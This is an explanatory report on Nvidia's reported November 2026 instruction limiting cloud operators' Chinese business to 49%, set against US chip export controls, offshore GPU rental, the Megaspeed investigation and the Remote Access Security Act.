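# Nvidia's 49% limit on cloud partners' Chinese business (November 2026)

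## AI chips, the cloud business and US export controls

The *Financial Times* reported on November 3, 2026 that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, had told companies that rent out its chips that at most 49% of their business could go to Chinese customers. According to the newspaper, Nvidia gave the instruction orally and applied it to new contracts worldwide. The limit concerns rentals because US export controls had kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022, and they had turned to renting them abroad. A US license rule on such rentals took effect on November 19, 2026.

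### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. The most important calculation is a multiplication followed by an addition. An AI model consists largely of these operations, applied to the user's input. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training is the search for good ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), developers feed large quantities of data into the model, use an algorithm to evaluate the outputs, and adjust the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Running the trained model to answer a question is called inference.

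A server is a computer that does work for users elsewhere. One built for AI often holds eight GPUs. A rack is a cabinet of servers with shared power and, increasingly, shared cooling. A cluster is a set of racks on a network fast enough for all their chips to work on one job, and a data center is the building that houses it.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would need more than 10,000 years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year if no time were wasted. In practice some time is lost because the chips cannot work independently. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so developers split it across many, and they split the training data too. Each chip calculates how its share of the data should change the model's weights, and the chips then exchange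 results before the next step can begin. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from a Washington research center, compares such a cluster to thousands of factory floors that must constantly coordinate. Slow links or slow memory leave fast processors idle, so US regulators have at various times measured link and memory speed as well as processing speed.

### From Nvidia to the user

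Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which distributors resell. The buyer is usually a cloud operator, a company that owns or runs data centers and rents out their computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing of every kind. Neoclouds, such as the American company CoreWeave, are cloud operators that mainly rent out AI chips.

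A cloud operator's customers, called tenants, rent anything from a single GPU for an hour to a whole cluster for several years. They send programs and data over a network and get back the results, while the hardware stays where it is. US documents call this infrastructure as a service, or remote access. Some tenants resell part of what they rent. There can therefore be several sales between Nvidia and the company whose model runs on the chip, and Nvidia may be a party only to the first, so it can know who bought a server without knowing who uses it.

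### How US export controls work

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called an export license, to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, oversees exports of items with both civilian and military uses. BIS states in advance how it will treat license applications. Under a presumption of approval, an applicant can expect to receive a license. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application, and under a presumption of denial, it nearly always refuses.

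These powers extend outside the United States. A license requirement can cover resales between foreign countries or within one. It can also cover foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used US technology, software or equipment, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. BIS can therefore still control a chip made in Taiwan and resold in Malaysia.

BIS's Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The list had 22 members in 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The chip rules treat Macau much like the countries on this list.

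BIS also needs a way to decide which chips count as advanced. Since 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS may match the speed on a chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

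In an example from BIS, a chip performs 300 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which the industry counts as 600 trillion operations. Its TPP is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP, since 2 × 150 × 16 is also 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Some chips run faster on data with many zeros because they can skip the zeros, but exporters must use the slower speed, for data without that shortcut.

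A data-center chip falls in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets the second test if that area is about 270 square millimeters or less. The second test exists because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. BIS has another class for somewhat weaker chips. It also controls computers that contain the most advanced chips, so installing one in a server does not exempt it.

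### The rules from 2022 to May 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It said China could use them to modernize its military, design weapons and carry out mass surveillance. Whether a chip needed a license initially depended on both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 needed one, so the company designed substitutes for China, the A800 and H800, with link speeds of 400 gigabytes a second. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

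BIS responded a year later in the rule that introduced TPP. It dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and Nvidia then announced a weaker chip for China, the H20. The same rule, in force from November 17, 2023, also changed the test for buyers, which matters more for the rental business. The 2022 controls had depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary abroad. Under the new rule, exporters needed a license for any recipient, wherever located, if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) had its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. If a Chinese company owned a Singapore business through two holding companies, exporters now needed a license to sell that business chips that a Singaporean-owned firm could buy without one. BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption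 of denial.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to every country. Buyers from 18 allied countries could generally avoid the license by certifying that they met certain conditions. Most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import between 2025 and 2027, with larger amounts for data-center companies that passed a security review. The strict rules for China did not change. BIS justified the worldwide requirement partly by citing press reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

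Among other conditions, allied buyers had to certify that they would get permission before renting companies from outside the allied group enough cloud computing power to train the most advanced models.

That condition never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out. BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one more than a year later, according to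 two lawyers at Holland & Knight, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. They add that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The office could not force BIS to resume enforcement, but the finding added to exporters' confusion.

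In the meantime, the US loosened its policy on direct sales to China. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. On January 15, 2026, it moved a more powerful class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

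The conditions required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and the exporter to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Like Nvidia's 49% limit, this was a percentage cap, but it applied to chip sales rather than rentals. Applicants also had to list remote users from China and several other countries, and the Chinese recipient had to screen its own customers.

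The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. License applications for Chinese-owned companies anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial. A Chinese company might therefore get a license to put H200 chips in a data center in Shanghai, but it had almost no chance of getting one for its subsidiary in Singapore.

By the spring of 2026 some exporters doubted whether the subsidiary needed a license, because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. For the most advanced chips, the rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement into the section that held the new worldwide requirement, and BIS had then said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. On May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that the headquarters requirement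 still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so exporters needed licenses to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on June 17, confirmed that the requirement also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

BIS made one exception, for "bona fide" data-center operators that otherwise followed the regulations. They did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define which operators were bona fide.

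### Receiving a chip and using one

The guidance of May 2026 was about exports of hardware. A cloud customer uses a chip without receiving it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated cloud computing separately from such exports. BIS (2009) took up the question in an advisory opinion after companies had begun to rent out computing capacity for storing data and running programs. A later advisory opinion, BIS (2014), described the outcome, which was that the service of providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations.

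After the 2023 rule, BSA, a software industry group, understood that BIS was considering restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised against controls on American companies that rent computing to Chinese ones. This was partly because the headquarters requirement already dealt with the case that most worried CSET, in which a Chinese cloud company runs its own data centers outside China. The requirement did not cover data centers abroad with non-Chinese owners and Chinese tenants.

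There were exceptions by 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the January demand for lists of remote users a significant departure from the old policy and a possible sign of a wider rethink. In May 2025, BIS had also warned about training AI models for Chinese parties where the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS could put a foreign company that did so on its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need special licenses, even if the company had broken no export rule.

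For ordinary commercial work, the rules still restricted who could receive a chip but not who could use it over a network. An exporter needed a license to ship a rack of advanced Nvidia servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and could expect a refusal. If it shipped the same rack to a Malaysian-owned cloud operator, BIS was not enforcing any license requirement based on the destination, and the operator could then rent the servers to that subsidiary or to its parent in Beijing.

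## Renting chips outside China

In offshore rental, a Chinese company rents AI chips in a data center outside China and uses them over a network. By early 2026, this was one of the easiest ways for Chinese developers to use chips they could not buy. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipments.

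### How a deal works

Suppose a developer in Beijing wants to train a model on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200. No exporter can expect a license to send them to China, so the developer signs a contract with a Malaysian-owned cloud operator. The contract states how much computing power the developer will get, from what date and for how long, and it may require a large deposit. The operator orders the servers and installs them in Malaysia, in its own data center or in space leased from a data-center company. The operator owns the chips throughout, and the developer pays only to use them.

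The developer's engineers can do all the work from Beijing. They send their training data and programs to Malaysia over the internet, start the training run and monitor its progress remotely. When it finishes, they download the model's weights, which they can then run on any suitable chips, including Chinese ones. The developer pays for the computing abroad, and no chips cross the Chinese border.

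A cloud operator keeps more control over the chips it rents out than a seller has over the chips it sells. Tang and Tran note that operators already measure each customer's use for billing and can in principle cut a customer off immediately. That would stop a training run but would not take back a model the customer had already downloaded. The operator may also not know who the customer is. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules.

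### Subsidiaries, smuggling and licensed sales

Press reports often discuss offshore rental together with three other ways of getting chips, which US law treats differently.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy chips and run them in its own data center abroad. The 2023 headquarters rule requires a license for this because a Chinese group owns the chips, even if they sit in the same Malaysian town as rented ones and do the same work. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who told Reuters that such subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of chips during the year or so when exporters doubted that rule. The estimate comes from one anonymous person and covers purchases, not rentals. Nvidia said BIS's May 2026 guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about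 the license requirement by letter.

Smugglers bring the hardware itself into China without a license. US prosecutors brought the largest recent US case in March 2026, charging Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, the company's general manager in Taiwan, and a man they called a "fixer". They allege that the three sent servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody had accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing as of that month.

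eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. The Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered the servers as if for itself. Supermicro often assembled them in the US, then sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm took off the original packaging, put the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The figure of $2.5 billion that headlines attached to the case is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. For servers that actually went to China, the Justice Department gave a figure of more than half a billion dollars in a few weeks of spring 2025, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported.

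A cloud operator and a smuggler's front company can look alike at first. Both are non-Chinese buyers in Southeast Asia that order far more servers than local customers seem to need. An inspector can tell them apart by checking whether the servers are still in the data center.

The US also licenses some chip sales to China, and since January 2026 these can include the H200. Chinese buyers own these chips and run them in China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip China could legally import, but it is weaker than a Blackwell chip. Offshore rental therefore gave Chinese developers better hardware than the new licenses did. It also avoided China's own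 import restrictions. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing has reportedly approved foreign chips selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones.

### Megaspeed's business

Megaspeed International, a cloud operator in Singapore, is an unusually well-documented example of the rental business. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was once an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, but another Singapore company, Swiftdata, has been its registered owner since late 2023. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, ran Megaspeed for part of the time after that.

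Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, although it lost $20 million that year. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) first connected these purchases to Chinese users in detail. Reporters visited sites in four countries, examined shipment records and interviewed more than 30 people. They found that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the newspaper put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia chips at about $2 billion.

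Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) identifies the main customer as Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The $16.7 billion in the article's title is the same total in Singapore dollars. Some of the largest entries are below, with US dollar amounts from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

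| Megaspeed's dealings with | What the entry covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (Apex) | Refundable deposit for 615 systems, March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
| Customer (Apex) | Refundable deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Customer | Additional 44,820 petaflops of computing power, due by February 28, 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Customer | 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
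| Customer | 625 systems for a project in Indonesia | about $340 million |
| Supplier | 249 GB300 Blackwell modules, July 2025 | $804 million |
| Supplier | 2,362 servers with H100 chips | $578 million |
| Supplier | 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million |
| Landlord (YTL DC South, Malaysia) | 96 megawatts of data-center capacity for seven years, May 2025 | $897 million |

The Straits Times lists all five customer entries under Alibaba, though it names Apex only for the deposits. AsiaOne describes the $1.52 billion as an order, not a deposit. The supplier was Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023. In one chain of contracts, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought Aivres servers containing Nvidia's chips, placed them in leased buildings and rented them to Apex. Other entries cover data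 centers in Thailand and Indonesia.

The $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans, amendments to earlier contracts and about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it does not measure Megaspeed's sales. It can also include the same machines twice, once when Megaspeed buys them and again when it rents them out. The table seems to contain two examples of this, including a customer agreement for 2,248 modules and a Speedmatrix order for the same number of H200 servers.

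The other match takes some arithmetic. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and a rack of 72 GB300 chips performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. The customer agreement for 44,820 petaflops therefore works out as follows:

44,820 ÷ 180 = 249 racks

Speedmatrix ordered that many GB300 modules in July 2025. These are inferences from the numbers, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

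The 249 racks would hold about 18,000 Blackwell chips. Together, these could realistically perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run in two or three months. At full speed it would take about 26 days, but real clusters run well below that. Speedmatrix's listed orders also include about 6,500 H100 and H200 servers, or some 52,000 chips at eight per server, which brings the total to around 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers filled or who used all the equipment. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, or whether Chinese companies used it remotely.

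Alibaba's payments were much larger than a monthly rental bill. Reuters reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The two deposits in March 2025 each came to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's GB300 order in July cost $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the systems were similar, the deposits were large enough to cover most or all of the hardware's price.

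Apex also had a claim on the hardware. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged specified computing and network equipment to Apex as security, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Speedmatrix still owned the equipment, but Apex had rights over it if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations. The pledge was still in force in November 2026. In May 2026 Culper Research, an American firm that bets on share prices falling, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by sending billions of dollars through Apex. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its allegation alone is weak evidence, but the deposits and the pledge are consistent with it.

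### The investigations

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs that chips may have been illegally diverted to prohibited users or places. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean officials also inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

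The order for 249 GB300 modules from Aivres is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres delivered them, Megaspeed got Nvidia's newest chips despite the ban. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia at one stage defended Megaspeed, saying that it had no Chinese shareholders and that export rules permitted its cloud services. Thairath Online reported that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and found no evidence of diversion.

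Singapore's police began their own investigation in 2025. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in November 2026.

That month the case became a political scandal in the United States. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US authorities suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. China denied this, and Reuters could not verify the reports. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later. Megaspeed said Alice Huang had left in August 2025. It also announced an inquiry into its own practices, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*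 (2026).

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. That is a lower standard than finding that they had done so. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS had worded the listing broadly enough to stop sales of foreign-made chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS said the wording was broad enough.

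Five days later Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Unlike renting out chips in Malaysia, this would have required bringing the hardware into China. Huang's link to the data center does not by itself prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

### Why companies thought rental was lawful

Investigators were looking for chips that had gone to forbidden users or places, but before November 2026 most companies and lawyers thought it was legal to rent out chips that stayed in Malaysia. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, and the headquarters rule did not cover non-Chinese operators with Chinese customers. *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, likewise described US law as letting the government regulate exports of advanced chips but not foreigners' remote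 access to them.

Nvidia, which profited from the trade, said the rules permitted Megaspeed's cloud services. Representative Mike Lawler, who wanted to stop the trade, likewise told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Lawler had a reason to stress the gap because he was proposing a bill to close it, but Gabe Amo, his Democratic counterpart in the debate, also said that existing law did not explicitly cover remote access.

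A rental could still be illegal even if the customer had nothing to do with weapons or military intelligence. The New York Times wrote that an arrangement like Megaspeed's was "not necessarily illegal" but could be unlawful if the operator was acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

This exception matters for deals like Apex's because a customer that pays for most of the hardware in advance and holds a claim on it starts to look like a buyer. BIS could argue that the operator bought the chips for that customer, so the deal needed a license under the headquarters rule. The operator could answer that it still owned and ran the chips, and that a customer paying billions of dollars in advance would naturally want some security. How strong each argument is depends on details missing from the published records, such as who could decide where the chips went and who would keep them when the contract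 ended.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler's bill would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024. Lawler introduced the current version in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House passed it on January 12, 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of statements from Congress.

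The bill amends the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes as the main legal basis for controls on items with both civilian and military uses. That law covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The bill adds "remote access" throughout. Under the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, a case must meet these conditions:

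- A foreign person uses an item under US export jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- That person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said that if a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center, much as in the Malaysian deal above, the Commerce Department could require a license once it had determined that the access was a security risk. Several of the amendments also cover providing access, so BIS could regulate the cloud operator as well as its customer. The definition would include negligent access, but prosecutors would still have to prove the same level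 of intent for a criminal conviction.

The bill would let BIS write regulations restricting rentals, but would not ban any itself. BIS could decide which chips, users and amounts of computing power to cover. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The text that passed applies to any foreign person, although Baumgartner told the House that the definition was limited to people from countries of concern, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

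BIS did not necessarily need the new law to restrict offshore rental. Tang and Tran report that members of an expert working group thought it "quite doable" to control data centers abroad by attaching conditions to the original chip exports, such as requiring the buyer to screen its users and accept audits. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 also works through chip licenses. This approach is harder to apply to data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported, so the bill would matter more there. It could also help BIS restrict the rental of chips that had already been exported without such conditions.

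The House sent Lawler's Remote Access Security Act to the Senate on January 13, 2026, where it went to the Banking Committee. The online bill tracker Congress Docket showed no further action as of June. In late November, ChinaTechNews.com reported that three other export-control bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were on course to join the annual defense bill, but it did not mention Lawler's.

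## What was reported about the 49% limit, and what is confirmed

While Lawler's bill was pending in the Senate, Nvidia reportedly began to restrict offshore rental on its own. The *Financial Times* first reported the 49% limit on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, and almost everything known about it still comes from that report. The newspaper cited five unnamed people, and Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny their account.

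### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told cloud operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026) restated this as a 49% limit on Chinese business in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. The two figures are equivalent, but neither account defines "services" or "Chinese".

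Stan describes the five sources only as people familiar with the matter, so they could be Nvidia employees, customers or outsiders. A sales manager who passed on the instruction would know its wording, while a customer would know only what its Nvidia contact said. Five people are unlikely to have invented the same rule, but they could all have heard about it from a single source.

Nvidia gave the instruction "in recent months", according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a summary on a Ukrainian technology site. Nobody seems to have reported a more exact date. According to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026), BIS announced its remote access rule only on November 16, so Nvidia was not simply complying with that rule, though it may have expected it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 after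 roughly two weeks of press controversy, as Stanciuc reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026). Nvidia was already passing on the limit before that controversy began.

It is unclear whether the limit was Nvidia's own idea. InternetUA and the Russian site ServerNews (*NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем*, 2026) both discuss it alongside Washington's efforts to cut off Chinese access to advanced chips abroad, but neither reports that a US official asked for it.

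Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed the instruction on by word of mouth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that Nvidia does not appear to have put it in any official document. InternetUA, which took its summary from another Ukrainian site, reports that the same teams monitor whether operators comply. That would be a much bigger claim, because Nvidia would need figures on the operators' customers. Stan, Tom's Hardware and ServerNews all say only that the teams passed the instruction on, so InternetUA's version is probably a translation error.

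Sales staff in two countries may word an oral rule differently, and an operator unsure whether it complies has no text to check.

According to InternetUA and ServerNews, the limit applies to Nvidia's customers everywhere, not only to the Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies. It would make no difference to many operators. An American neocloud that does a tenth of its business with Chinese companies, for example, already complies. But if the limit refers to revenue, a Malaysian operator whose only tenant is Chinese would need at least $51 million from non-Chinese customers for every $49 million that tenant pays. One Singapore company complained that such customers are hard to find.

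The rule applies only to new contracts, so a multi-year rental agreement signed in 2025 could continue until it expires. The accounts leave some doubt about what kind of contract this means. Stan writes of existing "agreements", which could include an operator's purchases from Nvidia, while InternetUA refers only to rental agreements. If the rule applies to new purchases, an operator with mostly Chinese tenants might have to change its business before placing its next order.

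Stan also reports that Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before. Nvidia had already restricted who could buy its chips, but the 49% limit concerns whom an approved buyer may serve. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and ServerNews describes a "white list" of organizations that had passed Nvidia's checks against resale to China. According to ServerNews, the list cut the number of Nvidia's Asian customers by more than half, and smuggling into China fell. ServerNews also writes that the stricter vetting pushed Chinese companies toward renting from foreign cloud operators. If so, Nvidia was now limiting a business that its earlier policy had helped expand.

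### How Nvidia and Beijing responded

When AFP asked about the report, Nvidia answered with a general statement. According to Stan, the company argued that the United States could win the AI race only if American AI infrastructure succeeded worldwide. It added that US policy encourages cloud providers to build their services on American technology.

According to InternetUA, Nvidia also said that American developers of models and applications need data centers with American chips as a foundation for competing abroad. The company said that long-standing US policy helps cloud services built on American infrastructure attract customers in any region of the world, and that this brings the United States prosperity, influence and jobs.

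In its reply, Nvidia argued for selling widely, which is odd for a company that had just told its customers to sell less to China. The two positions are compatible, since an operator that obeys the limit can still do almost half its business with Chinese companies. But Nvidia did not mention the 51% figure or Chinese customers.

Nvidia did not deny the report, which is weak evidence that it was right. If Nvidia had given no such instruction, it could easily have said so. It also had reasons not to confirm a true report, since Chinese customers would have disliked the limit and American critics of offshore rental could have asked why Nvidia allowed as much as 49%.

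Nvidia has reportedly opposed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would restrict the same business by law. The Korea Daily writes that the company warned the bill could expose it, its customers and its distributors to significant legal risks. Nvidia could consistently oppose the bill and impose its own limit, because it can loosen or drop an oral instruction whenever it likes, and an operator that ignores one risks losing its supply of chips but does not break the law.

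Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she was not aware of the report and that China wanted everyone involved to treat companies of all nationalities in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. She did not confirm that Chinese companies had run into the limit or announce any action against Nvidia. Later that month, the Chinese government reacted more strongly to the US remote access rule, threatening countermeasures.

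### Later versions of the limit

Within days, reports began to describe the limit differently. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, called it a revenue threshold. On November 26, the American broadcaster CNBC reported on the companies that sell Nvidia's chips. According to a summary of that report by Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, Nvidia would not sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

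| Date in 2026 | Account | What the limit measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | *Financial Times*, as summarized by Stan | Services | At least 51% to non-Chinese companies |
| November 3 | Tom's Hardware | Overall business | At most 49% with Chinese companies |
| November 7 | Udinmwen | Revenue | At least 51% non-Chinese |
| November 26 | CNBC, as summarized by Stan | GPUs | At most half to Chinese companies |
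| November 26 | CNBC, as summarized by The Korea Daily | GPU computing capacity | At most 50% to Chinese companies |

These differences could matter to an operator whose Chinese tenants rent fewer than half its GPUs, but the newest and most expensive ones. It might comply with a limit on GPUs but break one on revenue. The versions may differ because journalists paraphrased the rule loosely, or because Nvidia's staff explained it in different ways.

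CNBC also reported that Nvidia would stop selling to an operator that broke the requirement. The summaries of the *Financial Times* report mention the requirement but no penalty.

Both summaries of CNBC's report attribute the limit to Nvidia itself. Stan writes that the company "had said" it would not sell to such customers, and The Korea Daily that it had "previously stated" this. A public statement by Nvidia would confirm the limit, but neither summary gives a date, a document or a spokesperson's name. Stan's article links the sentence to her own account of the *Financial Times* report, in which Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit. Most likely, Nvidia had "said" it to its customers, as the *Financial Times* had reported.

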